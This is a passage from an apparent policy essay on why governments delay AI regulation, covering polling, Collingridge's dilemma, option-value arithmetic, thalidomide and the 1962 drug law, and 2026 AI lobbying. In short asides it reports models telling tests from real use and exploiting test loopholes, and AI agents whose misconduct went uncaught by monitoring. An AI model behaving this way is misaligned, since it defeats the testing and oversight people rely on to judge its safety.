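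A short period of public attention can still have lasting effects. Downs noted that agencies and programs created during the enthusiastic stage often survive after the public has lost interest. The federal government took over airport screening, for example, and its employees were still checking passengers long after most Americans had stopped thinking about hijackers every day.

### AI in the 2026 polls

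Whether AI has low salience depends heavily on how pollsters ask about it. A Quinnipiac University poll in late September 2026 found that 91 percent of American adults considered guardrails on AI important, and 86 percent supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development (EconoTimes, *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms*, 2026).

But it is easy to agree that an issue is important when an interviewer has just raised it. The same article reports an October survey by the Associated Press and the research center NORC, in which adults could pick several issues as among the most important to their vote in the midterm elections. Thirty-five percent picked AI, compared with 85 percent for the economy, 69 percent for health care and 64 percent for the war with Iran. AI mattered to many adults, but to far fewer than the leading issues did.

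AI does even worse when voters must choose a single issue. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), published on election day, about four in ten voters named the economy as the most important issue facing the country, and about three in ten named the state of democracy. That left about three in ten for all other issues, including AI.

Even for a voter who ranks AI first, the issue can't decide the vote if both candidates favor safety standards or neither mentions them. None of these questions measures how many people would abandon a candidate over AI, and the number is probably well below 35 percent.

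Politicians act on what they expect voters to care about. In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), a spring survey, senior congressional staff named the three issues they thought would matter most to voters in the midterms. Only 6 percent included AI or data centers, while 93 percent included inflation and the cost of living. Staff may have changed their minds after the events of the summer, but the next Congress will face the same competition for its time. Sanders and Catalini (2026) reported in October, in *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran*, that about eight in ten registered voters wanted the next Congress to make lowering the cost of living one of its highest priorities.

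Much of the concern about AI is also about data centers. In the Quinnipiac poll, 72 percent opposed an AI data center in their own community, and in a Gallup survey 30 percent of registered voters called data-center construction extremely important to their vote. Data centers are unusually easy to notice because they are visible, use electricity and occupy a specific place. Voters angry about a data center may want their county to refuse it a building permit, but that would do little to control the capabilities of a model trained elsewhere.

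### Attention doesn't choose the response

Data centers illustrate a more general objection to the low-salience explanation, which is that it can explain when a government acts but is little help in predicting what the government will do. Officials who suddenly have the public's attention can restrict the technology, but they can also pay the victims, fire someone, or appoint a commission and wait for interest to fade.

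Within eleven days of the attacks of September 2001, Congress passed a rescue package for the airlines worth up to $15 billion in grants and loan guarantees. Federal airport screening followed eight weeks later, so the same public attention led to both a subsidy and a takeover. The response to Hurricane Katrina was similarly mixed. The head of FEMA resigned within weeks, and the federal government paid out more than $94.8 billion in relief. Congress also reorganized the agency and provided $3.6 billion for levees and other flood control.

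Kingdon would answer that a policy's content comes largely from the proposals already available, and Birkland's evidence suggests that it also depends on which groups are organized enough to use the moment. Both answers are plausible, but both rely on factors other than salience. Low salience explains well why a legislature leaves a bill alone for years. Once people are paying attention, the outcome depends on other things, including who would have to pay and whether officials have the legal power to act. By late September 2026, AI safety had the attention of the president and the largest developers, who signed an accord on it, yet Senate talks on an AI bill stalled that same month.

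## Uncertainty about harms and the case for waiting

Until an accident happens, legislators usually have only laboratory results, forecasts and expert opinion to judge a danger by, and the experts may disagree. This uncertainty can explain delay even where voters are attentive and no company is lobbying. It can also justify delay, because a government that waits may learn enough to avoid an expensive mistake.

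### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge gave the best-known account of this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, a government could change it easily, but nobody knows enough about its harms to say what should change. By the time the harms are clear, people have built factories, careers and habits around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

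In 1900 Americans owned about 8,000 cars, and a legislature could have demanded almost anything of the manufacturers. But nobody foresaw the smog over Los Angeles, which the chemist Arie Haagen-Smit traced to car exhaust in the early 1950s. By then Americans owned tens of millions of cars, and whole suburbs depended on them.

Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would help much. He recommended choosing technologies and policies that are easy to correct after a mistake.

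History refutes a literal reading of the dilemma, under which control would be impossible at every stage. *Social Control of Technological Risks* (Parson 2016) reviewed several decades of mostly environmental and safety regulation and found that the difficulty of control varies a lot. Governments have done fairly well with new technologies that cause harm in familiar ways. A new engine may be hard to understand, but chemists already know what its exhaust gases do to lungs. Governments have also managed some risks that nobody could calculate well. Aviation and nuclear power have few or highly standardized facilities, competent operators and layers of backup equipment, so regulators could demand a lot of caution without knowing exactly which failure to expect. Parson makes a similar point about early recombinant DNA research, where public funding gave the authorities leverage over the scientists.

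The hard cases include materials that everyone had thought harmless, technologies whose effects depend mainly on how people use them, and broad fields grouped under a single name. Parson put AI among the broad fields. A rule for "AI" could cover both a spam filter and an agent that can break into a company's network, so it is likely to be too strict for one or too lenient for the other.

Only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models, which makes frontier AI easier to regulate and more like nuclear power than Parson's category suggests. This advantage disappears when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, because anyone with enough computing power can then run the model.

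### Why assessment in advance so often fails

The obvious response to Collingridge is to study a technology carefully before it spreads. Governments have tried this since about 1970 through technology assessments and environmental impact statements. Parson concludes that these have rarely guided decisions as their founders hoped. They have tended to shift to easier questions or become paperwork.

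The effects of a new technology are hard to assess early for several reasons. The technology keeps changing, so assessors may study a version that nobody ends up using. Its effects also depend on how people respond to it. For example, when cars became more fuel-efficient, driving became cheaper and people drove more, which canceled up to a third of the fuel savings. The benefits of an innovation are usually immediate and go to identifiable people, while the harms tend to be delayed and spread over everyone. An honest assessment may therefore have to compare a firm sales forecast with a vague concern about future harm.

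Politics can also distort how officials treat uncertainty. Scientists can rarely say exactly how many fish a fleet can safely catch. In a 1993 article that Parson cites, Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters argue that political pressure pushes officials toward the optimistic end of the range of estimates, which leads to overfishing even under laws meant to prevent it.

### What waiting is worth

Economists use the term "option value" for the benefit of keeping a choice open until more information arrives. This benefit is sometimes large enough to justify waiting.

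Suppose a control costs 10 units and would prevent a catastrophe that costs 1,000. If nobody acts, the catastrophe has a 2 percent chance of happening. Let q be the chance that a clear warning arrives in time to act, given that the catastrophe is coming.

A government that acts now pays 10. A government that waits pays nothing in the 98 percent of cases in which no catastrophe was coming. In the other 2 percent, it either gets the warning and pays 10 for the control, or gets no warning and loses 1,000. On average, waiting costs

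0.02 × [1,000(1 − q) + 10q] = 20(1 − q) + 0.2q.

Waiting costs 20 if a warning never comes, twice as much as acting, but only 0.2 if a warning always comes. The two policies cost the same when 20 − 19.8q = 10, so waiting is better only if q is more than about 0.51. At q = 0.8, waiting costs 4.16, and the option value is the 5.84 that the government saves by not acting immediately.

Whether waiting is better depends heavily on the size of the loss. If the catastrophe would cost 10,000, waiting costs 200(1 − q) + 0.2q and is better only if q is more than about 0.95.

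It is easy to overestimate q because three steps must all succeed. Some sign of the danger has to appear, officials have to recognize it, and they have to get a control working before the catastrophe. If each step has an 80 percent chance of succeeding, given that the earlier ones did, q is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.512. That is barely enough for the smaller loss. For the larger loss, each step would need about a 98 percent chance.

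For AI, the evidence on q is mixed. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that testing models before release had become harder, because models more often distinguished tests from real use and exploited loopholes in the tests. A dangerous ability could therefore go unnoticed. But some warnings have worked. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models after their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons, and in 2026 government testers detected sharp rises in hacking ability. Nobody can estimate q reliably. One can argue that it is above one half, but I would want far better evidence before betting that it is above 0.95.

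### What the example leaves out

The example assumes that the control always works. Suppose it prevents the catastrophe only half the time, whether the government imposes it early or late. Acting now then costs 20 on average: 10 for the control and 10 for the catastrophes it fails to stop. Waiting costs 20 − 9.8q, so it is better whenever there is any chance of a warning. People who doubt that a proposed AI rule would work therefore have a reasonable argument for waiting, even if they take the danger seriously.

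A control can also do harm, and its cost of 10 has to include the benefits people lose. If the full cost is above 20, acting early is a mistake even when no warning will ever come. Nuclear power shows how large such hidden harms might be. Parson cites an estimate that radiation from Chernobyl will eventually cause about 4,000 cancer deaths, and another that pollution from American coal plants killed 13,200 people in 2010 alone. If strict reactor rules kept some coal plants running, those rules caused deaths. Parson himself counts reactor safety as a success, though he allows that the system may contain too much precaution.

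Delay can make control more expensive, as Collingridge warned. This has a limited effect in the example because the government pays the higher price only in the rare case that it gets a warning. If late control costs 100 instead of 10, the threshold for q rises only from 0.51 to 0.56. If it costs 500, however, waiting is never better, even with a guaranteed warning. Such a figure is not absurd for an entrenched technology that half the economy uses.

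### Irreversibility cuts both ways

Option value began as an argument for caution about development. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a wild area when nobody yet knows how much people will value it. Land left alone can still be developed later, but development can't be undone. They showed that this is a reason to develop less than a simple comparison of expected costs and benefits would suggest.

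Opponents of regulation can also argue from irreversibility. The economist Robert Pindyck pointed out in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (2000) that lasting environmental damage is a reason to act early. But money spent on pollution equipment cannot be recovered, which is a reason to wait until the damage is better understood.

A catastrophe that kills many people is irreversible, and so are some smaller steps in AI. Bengio and colleagues note that a developer cannot recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. A warning that arrives the week after such a release may come too late for anyone to control the model itself.

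Premature rules can also be hard to undo, and can make stronger ones more difficult to introduce. From 1966, American cigarette packs had to carry a mild warning that smoking "may be hazardous to your health." *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) describes how weak federal regulation of this kind overrode more assertive efforts by the states. South Dakota, for example, had considered requiring a skull and crossbones.

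These two kinds of permanence are not equally bad. A legislature can repeal a law, though it often doesn't, while nobody can undo a pandemic. But a bad law can also cause deaths that repeal can't undo, for instance by delaying a medicine.

Parson proposes acting early with controls that regulators can tighten, loosen or redirect as they learn more. This would make a mistaken rule less damaging without giving up protection in the meantime. However, legislators would have to give technical agencies more power, which Parson admits raises questions of accountability. Some advanced models already escape SB 53's computing threshold, which shows why a fixed rule is risky for AI.

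### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues call the AI version of this problem the "evidence dilemma." AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their effects takes time to collect. Acting too early may entrench rules that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) uses the same term five months later, with a different emphasis. The panel warns in its summary that by the time the evidence exists it may be too late to act, but its definition of the term leaves out the danger of acting too soon. This makes the dilemma sound more like a plain argument for acting quickly. The two reports are also not fully independent, because the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the first and co-chairs the panel that wrote the second.

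Bommasani and colleagues made a fuller case for acting early in a report that Governor Gavin Newsom requested in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier AI safety bill. They argue that policymakers should consider evidence from simulations, adversarial tests and comparisons with past technologies, as well as harms that have already happened. They point out that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do enormous damage.

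The nuclear comparison slightly overstates how reliable AI forecasting is. Physicists in 1945 had a well-tested theory of fission, whereas Bommasani and colleagues themselves describe the scientific foundations of modern AI as immature. A closer parallel might be an engineer who has seen cracks in a new type of bridge but has no good theory of when such bridges fall. The cracks are real evidence, and it would be foolish to ignore them, but nobody could use them to calculate the date of a collapse.

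Opponents of waiting also argue that a technology becomes harder to fix over time. The designers of the early internet built it for a small community of users who trusted one another, and paid little attention to security. In 1988 a graduate student released a program meant to count the connected machines, but it copied itself out of control and hit 5 to 10 percent of them within a day. By the time the internet had become a commercial network, its basic design was very difficult to correct.

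Britain's Stern Review estimated in 2006 that unchecked climate change would cost at least 5 percent of world output each year, and perhaps 20 percent, while cutting emissions would cost about 1 percent. On those estimates, waiting for certainty is a poor bet. But the estimates relied on decades of physical science, and there is nothing as solid for AI. Even with that evidence, economists argued fiercely about the climate estimates, partly over how much weight to give to future generations.

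The report's choice of cases is another weakness, because the early warnings about the internet, tobacco and fossil fuels were all right. A fair test would include early warnings that were wrong, and the report examines none in comparable detail. But its best argument, that some early policies are worth having mainly because they produce evidence, doesn't depend on these cases. The report recommends disclosure, protection for whistleblowers, outside testing of models and a system for reporting harmful incidents.

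The worked example shows why this is a good idea. If q is only 0.4, waiting costs 12.1, so acting now at a cost of 10 is better. A reporting requirement that costs 1 and raises q to 0.7 would reduce the cost of waiting to 6.1, or 7.1 including the requirement itself. Waiting with the requirement in place would then be better than either acting now or waiting without it. SB 53, which California enacted three months after the report, is largely a law of this kind. It is not known whether it will raise q by anything like that much.

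### When experts disagree

Bommasani and colleagues reported in June 2025 that experts drew very different conclusions from the same incomplete evidence about AI-enabled biological attacks, hacking and loss of control. Some thought such dangers were decades away, while others thought society-wide harm could come within months.

Skeptics have developed their position since then. In April 2025 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that AI is comparable to electricity or the internet and that people should not think of it as a separate species. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) now call advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they believe that the speed at which people and organizations change will limit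 how fast it affects society. They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, and they want to measure progress toward that by repeatedly testing AI on long, open-ended tasks. In their first results, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents had written.

Other researchers expect much less time. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario with one ending in which AI systems kill nearly everyone by about 2030. The magazine Prospect contrasts his warnings with Narayanan and Kapoor's view. In *Big AI to humanity*, Butterick (2026) writes that workers at an AI company posted on social media in September 2026 about the possibility of AI ending human life. Butterick, a lawyer in several copyright cases against AI firms, considers most such scenarios science fiction.

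Disagreement among scientists about a technology's dangers gives officials an easy reason to wait. A minister who imposes a costly rule against the advice of respected scientists will get the blame if the danger turns out to be imaginary, but can quote those scientists to justify doing nothing.

However, this is a weaker reason to wait than it seems. The table shows how high q must be for waiting to be better, under three estimates of the catastrophe's probability. The control still costs 10, and the percentages are invented for illustration.

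| Chance of catastrophe | Loss of 1,000 | Loss of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Any q | 0.80 |
| 2% | 0.51 | 0.95 |
| 20% | 0.96 | Above 0.99 |

Suppose an official finds two experts equally credible, and one puts the risk at 0.5 percent while the other puts it at 20 percent. The average is 10.25 percent, and with a loss of 1,000, waiting is better only if q is above 0.91. Being unsure which expert is right therefore brings the official's decision much closer to the one the more worried expert would make. This gives a lot of influence to anyone willing to name a large number, so the accuracy of each expert's past predictions matters a great deal.

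Experts also disagree about how much time there would be between the first signs of trouble and a disaster. If Kapoor and colleagues are right that institutions slow everything down, there should be more time, but if AI can speed up its own development, there could be very little.

The experts agree more than the argument suggests. Kapoor and Bommasani helped write the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and Narayanan was a senior adviser to it, as was Geoffrey Hinton, who has often warned of catastrophe. Bommasani was also a lead writer of the California report. Kapoor and colleagues object to treating slower AI progress as the main way to keep people safe. They would put far more effort into resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. Their disagreement is about which measures to take, so an official can't fairly cite it as expert support for taking none.

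### Cause or excuse?

What officials do after uncertainty clears can show whether it was holding them back. In 1954, an American Cancer Society study found that smokers had a 52 percent higher death rate than nonsmokers. The Surgeon General formally linked smoking to lung cancer ten years later, and the first federal rule, a mild warning label, followed two years after that. According to Bommasani and colleagues, tobacco companies paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty about the danger even though their own research had confirmed it.

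Climate change followed a similar course. Scientists had understood the basic mechanism for more than a century. According to Parson, interests opposed to controls fabricated most of the later controversy over whether climate change was real and important.

Some of the hesitant legislators in these cases probably believed what the companies told them, in which case the uncertainty was a real cause of delay even though somebody had manufactured it. For others, it was a convenient excuse. Airport screening before 2001 is a clearer case. Officials did not know when an attack would come, but after the government's own tests they could hardly have doubted that the screening was bad.

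Another test is whether officials who say they are waiting for evidence are trying to get it. If they are sincerely unsure, they will fund research and say in advance which results would justify a control. Officials who want an excuse can ask for more studies indefinitely, as tobacco companies encouraged people to do.

By this test, many governments do badly on AI. The United Nations panel found that most countries lack the expertise to assess frontier models and that institutions for independent assessment are still at an early stage. At the launch of the panel's report in July 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres told governments not to wait, saying, "We can no longer say we did not know" (UN News, 2026). That overstates the evidence, which the report itself says lags behind the technology, and nobody knows how likely an AI catastrophe is. Given this uncertainty, officials can fairly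 hesitate over an expensive licensing system that might not work, but they have little excuse for failing to pay for independent tests, which both Kapoor and colleagues and the panel want more of.

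## Industry opposition before and after a disaster

The tobacco companies that paid to create public doubt about smoking each had a fortune to protect. Smokers together had more at stake, but no single smoker would have gained much by paying for a campaign in reply. The economist Mancur Olson explained this kind of imbalance in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). People who share an interest often fail to act on it, because each person benefits from the result whether or not they helped pay for it. Small groups whose members each have a lot to lose are much less prone to this problem.

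Suppose a safety rule would cost five firms $100 million each and benefit 300 million people by $5 each. The public would gain $1.5 billion and the firms would lose $500 million, so the rule is worth having. Suppose also that a $10 million campaign could raise or lower the rule's chance of passing by 20 percentage points. A campaign against the rule would be worth $20 million to each firm, so any one of them would pay for it alone. A campaign for the rule would be worth $300 million to the public but only $1 to each person, and somebody would have to raise the $10 million from people who know that their own contribution makes no difference.

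Governments do regulate concentrated industries against their will, although this, taken literally, would mean that they never do. The political scientist James Q. Wilson called such cases "entrepreneurial politics" because they usually depend on a politician or campaigner who takes up the public's cause and draws attention to it.

### Expertise and the threat of moving abroad

Steelmakers and dairy farmers benefit from Olson's logic too. Firms that develop a new technology have two further advantages.

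Most of the people who understand a dangerous technology work for the companies that develop it. An official who wants to know whether a test is feasible may need to ask the company that would have to run it. At a series of US Senate AI forums in 2023, senators asked technology executives what rules they could accept, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*. For a briefing in September 2026, Senator Sanders instead invited three outside experts and nobody from the large developers. Outsiders sometimes know things that the companies do not. Two researchers searching the internet had found misconduct by OpenAI's AI agents that no monitoring system had caught.

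The second advantage is that firms can warn that development will move abroad. The threat is fairly weak against rules on sales, since a drug company that moves to Switzerland still needs approval to sell to Americans. It is stronger against rules on development, because a company could train an AI model in another country, where the first government would have no power to inspect the work. In the American debate about AI, the usual warning is that Chinese companies will overtake American ones. American regulators cannot slow down a laboratory in China, and officials have their own military reasons to worry about one, so the argument can persuade people who do not care about the companies' profits.

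### Thalidomide and the drug law of 1962

Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee had taken on monopolies in steel, cars and banking before he turned to the price of medicines (Wilkening, 2021). His hearings began in December 1959. In one early example, a company charged pharmacists 17.9 cents for a hormone tablet that cost about 1.6 cents to make. The hearings also covered misleading advertisements, careless research and the difficulty of getting cheaper generic drugs, according to the Cry Wolf Project's *Kefauver-Harris Amendment of 1962*.

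Kefauver's 1961 bill dealt with both prices and quality. To lower prices, it would have made a company license its patented drug to competitors after three years. To improve quality, it would have required proof that a drug works and given the FDA more control over testing. The manufacturers fought the bill, and so did the American Medical Association, which thought that doctors rather than officials should judge whether a drug works. The Kennedy White House did not support it at first.

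According to an EBSCO reference article, Congress seemed ready to block reform or allow only mild measures. The patent provisions were dropped first. In June 1962, Senate staff, administration officials and lawyers for the drug manufacturers met without Kefauver and weakened much of the rest.

By then thalidomide had been off the German market for seven months. The German company Chemie Grünenthal had introduced it in the late 1950s as a sedative, and doctors also gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. Companies sold it in 46 countries and advertised it as completely safe, according to *Thalidomide-induced teratogenesis*, a medical history. More than 10,000 children were born with severe deformities.

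In September 1960, an American company applied to sell thalidomide. Frances Kelsey, the FDA officer who reviewed the application, thought the safety evidence was inadequate and repeatedly refused to approve the drug. But the company could still hand it out for research, and about 1,200 American doctors received it. The FDA linked the drug to birth defects in 17 American babies, though a later book argues that the true number was much higher.

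In July 1962 the *Washington Post* reported how Kelsey had kept thalidomide out of American pharmacies. President Kennedy then warned people at a press conference that they might have the drug in their medicine cabinets. Kefauver's bill came back with new provisions that the FDA had drafted, both chambers passed it unanimously, and Kennedy signed it on 10 October. Time's *Medicine* (1962) attributed the law to national shock over the drug rather than to Kefauver's three years of investigation.

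| Provision | In the final law? |
|---|---|
| Companies must prove that a drug works | Yes |
| A drug needs the FDA's actual approval, not just its silence | Yes |
| Companies must notify the FDA before testing a drug on people | Yes |
| Companies must tell doctors about side effects | Yes |
| Companies must license patented drugs to competitors | No |
| Other measures to increase price competition | Mostly no |

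According to *Orphans in the Market*, a history of drug policy, the result made the FDA the "gatekeeper" of the American market. This was full licensing, which Cavers had thought Congress would never accept in the 1930s.

The law's most famous requirement, that companies prove a drug works, had little to do with the disaster. Thalidomide was an effective sedative, and Kelsey had kept it off the market using the safety rules of 1938. Congress adopted the requirement largely because Kefauver had already prepared it, but it left out the price provisions he had also prepared. One possible reason is that the birth defects gave the public no new reason to care about patents. Another is that the companies would have fought hardest over patents, which were worth more to them than anything else in the bill. Both explanations are consistent with what happened.

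### How a disaster changes the fight

The timing suggests that publicity mattered more than the harm. Thousands of children had already been born with deformities when the drug companies' lawyers helped weaken the bill in June. A month later the same companies faced a president, a national press and millions of worried parents. The political scientist E. E. Schattschneider had described this process two years earlier in *The Semisovereign People*. He compared politics to a street fight in which the losing side wants bystanders to join and the winning side wants to keep them out.

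A disaster also solves much of the collective action problem Olson described, because newspapers inform the public and nobody has to raise $10 million to do it.

After a disaster, opposing regulation damages a company's reputation. A manufacturer that fights a safety rule in the month after a poisoning looks indifferent to the next one, whereas in an ordinary year it would look like any business complaining about paperwork. Customers usually can't tell a careful manufacturer from a careless one, so they lose trust in the whole industry, including firms that did nothing wrong. A careful firm can't easily regain that trust by praising its own products, but a regulator's approval might restore it, so some firms may come to prefer a rule they used to oppose.

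Opposition continues after a disaster, but it tends to move to details that few people follow, like the court-review provision that nearly spoiled the 1938 drug law. Time magazine remarked that the 1962 bill had changed so many times that few doctors or patients could tell what Congress had enacted.

### From 90 days to 30

A recent American example shows how industry pressure can work when no disaster has happened. In May 2026 the White House prepared an executive order on AI and cybersecurity, prompted by Mythos, an Anthropic model that is exceptionally good at finding security flaws in software. The draft asked developers to voluntarily give the government up to 90 days of access to their most powerful models before public release. A voluntary review would not have been state control, but Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*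 mentions reports that an earlier draft would have made it mandatory. According to PPC Land (2026), the draft circulated among selected industry representatives before it leaked.

President Trump was due to sign the order alongside technology executives on 21 May but called off the signing a few hours before. The version he signed on 2 June was still voluntary and had a 30-day window.

Little of what happened in between is on the record.

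| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Trump disliked parts of the order and feared for the US lead over China | Trump told reporters so |
| David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, phoned him to object | Unnamed sources, in several outlets |
| Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg helped to persuade Trump | Unnamed sources; Musk and Meta deny it |
| Technology companies wanted 14 days instead of 90 | Press reports |
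| Sacks secured the 30-day window | One unnamed source |

*Who killed Trump's AI order?* (Pigman, 2026) reports that Musk said he still didn't know what was in the order and that Trump had spoken to him only after declining to sign. Meta said much the same about Zuckerberg. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that both men talked to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, which is hard to reconcile with their accounts. According to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, Sacks won the 30-day window. He said on his podcast that government approval before release was "solving a problem that didn't really exist", because companies were already keeping such models from the public.

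Even if every unnamed source is right, the lobbyists may not have had to push very hard. One of Axios' sources said the main reason for the delay was that Trump "just hates regulation". *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the 30 days were probably a compromise between officials worried about security and officials sympathetic to the industry. That is plausible, but it is inferred from the order's text and the circumstances.

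The industry was also divided. Fortune (2026) reported at the time that Anthropic and OpenAI had both indicated they favored the voluntary review. They had less to lose from it because they and several competitors had already agreed to let the Commerce Department test their models before release. Olson's logic works best when a rule burdens every firm in an industry about equally, but this one burdened some firms more than others.

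### Lobbying and campaign money

OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61 percent more than a year earlier, according to the Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million in the same quarter, the most of any large technology company. Meta's total includes lobbying on matters unrelated to AI.

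Much of the growth in lobbying spending comes from younger companies. In the first half of the year, Anthropic nearly tripled its spending to $3.53 million and OpenAI nearly doubled its spending to $2.22 million, while Google and Microsoft spent about as much as before, according to digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of *Financial Times* reporting.

Far more money has gone into elections. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million from AI companies, executives and investors before the midterms. The money went to super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections, and to groups that do not disclose their donors. The center campaigns for limits on such spending. By its account, OpenAI and Anthropic are each worth close to $1 trillion, so the $180 million is less than a hundredth of one percent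 of their combined value. As Olson would have expected, the firms' spending on influence is small compared with what they have at stake.

Both sides of the debate over AI regulation have money, so Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety, was wrong to tell the Project On Government Oversight that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, describes two rival networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its largest donors. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

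The networks' most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's AI safety law and ran for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him in the Democratic primary, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner had also campaigned on AI safety.

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional races. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) calculated that by late October only 5 percent of the two super PAC networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Sledge concludes that the networks had realized how unpopular AI had become. They may also have preferred safe seats, where a donor can befriend a future member of Congress at little risk.

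One contested race showed that the industry's support can hurt a candidate's image. Groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. One race isn't enough to tell whether the nickname affected the result. But largely by building data centers, the AI industry seems to have acquired some of the bad reputation that other industries got from a disaster.

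These figures show how much effort the industry is making, but they are a poor measure of its results. Most Republicans whom either network supported in close races lost. If the unnamed sources are right about May, a few phone calls to the president achieved more than tens of millions of dollars in campaign spending.

### When companies ask for rules

On 9 September 2026 OpenAI's head of global affairs asked Congress to pass mandatory national safety rules before it adjourned. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) called for common tests, independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity and incident reporting. OpenAI emailed congressional offices with the same message that day, according to *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026).

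OpenAI went further on 30 November. *People must remain in control of the future*, by Brockman and the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposes that AI developers agree on limits to how far superintelligence, meaning AI more capable than people, may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods and people's own abilities improve. A developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, and the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as the measure. Perplexity is closely related to pretraining loss, which Kaplan considers a poor basis for a limit.

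There is a good case that OpenAI sincerely wants the rules it asked for in September. A company that slows down alone may lose customers and researchers to its rivals, so a cautious company has good reason to want a rule that binds them all. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models that month "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The heads of both OpenAI and Anthropic publicly favored a slowdown then. The rules would cover only a handful of rich laboratories and spare startups, whereas a company trying to burden small competitors would want them covered. OpenAI also endorsed some Californian bills that it had previously declined to support.

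Industries have often asked for regulation that suits them. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that this was the norm. In 1906, for example, the big Chicago meatpackers accepted federal inspection, which helped them sell meat abroad, and then made sure that taxpayers would pay for the inspections.

Several facts about OpenAI fit that history. The Next Web reports that OpenAI claims it already complies with the rules it requested in September, and that its president was helping to fund a super PAC that opposed state regulation. The four Californian bills it endorsed that day had already passed the legislature, so the endorsement could only help persuade the governor to sign them. The November proposal sets no first limit, names no inspector and includes no penalty. Faisal (2026) says in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that the proposal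 also doesn't mention government involvement, and that outsiders can't verify the perplexity figures OpenAI publishes.

An agreement among competitors to hold back their products might also violate antitrust law. Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for a waiver in September. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse". They are right that an exemption would need close supervision, since companies that may legally discuss safety limits could also agree to compete less hard. But a cap on capability would most disadvantage whichever company would otherwise have been ahead, so a confident leader would be unlikely to want one for commercial reasons, though a company that expected to be overtaken might.

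A company with thousands of employees can include both people who support regulation on principle and people who support it because it would help the business. The economist Bruce Yandle observed that laws against selling alcohol on Sundays had the support of Baptists, who disapproved of drinking, and of bootleggers, who could sell more when the shops were shut. In April, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI told Fortune (2026) that some of OpenAI's policy ideas, such as auditing and incident reporting, were good. He also criticized its executives' lobbying through Leading the Future.

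Outsiders cannot see OpenAI's motives, so it is more useful to ask whether the company supports specific rules that would burden it. Mandatory independent assessment probably would, if the assessors were free to report bad results. The November proposal places no burden on OpenAI until someone specifies the first limit.

If industry opposition were the main obstacle in Congress, a plea for regulation from OpenAI, one of the largest developers, should have made a law much easier to pass. Yet the Senate talks on an AI bill stalled within weeks of that plea. Opposition is therefore unlikely to have been the only obstacle, though it may still have played a part. Andreessen and Horowitz were still financing a campaign for light regulation, and asking for rules in general is easier than accepting a particular bill.

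## Missing legal authority and powers written in advance

Officials who have the public's attention, good evidence and a cooperative industry still need legal power to act. In 1937, the FDA could seize a poisonous medicine only because its label called it an "elixir". A government that wants to stop an AI model may find its existing laws just as poorly suited to the task.

To take control of a technology, a government generally needs a statute that lets a particular official order it, and money from the legislature to enforce the order. If the government takes property, it usually has to pay the owner. In the United States this duty comes from the Fifth Amendment to the Constitution.

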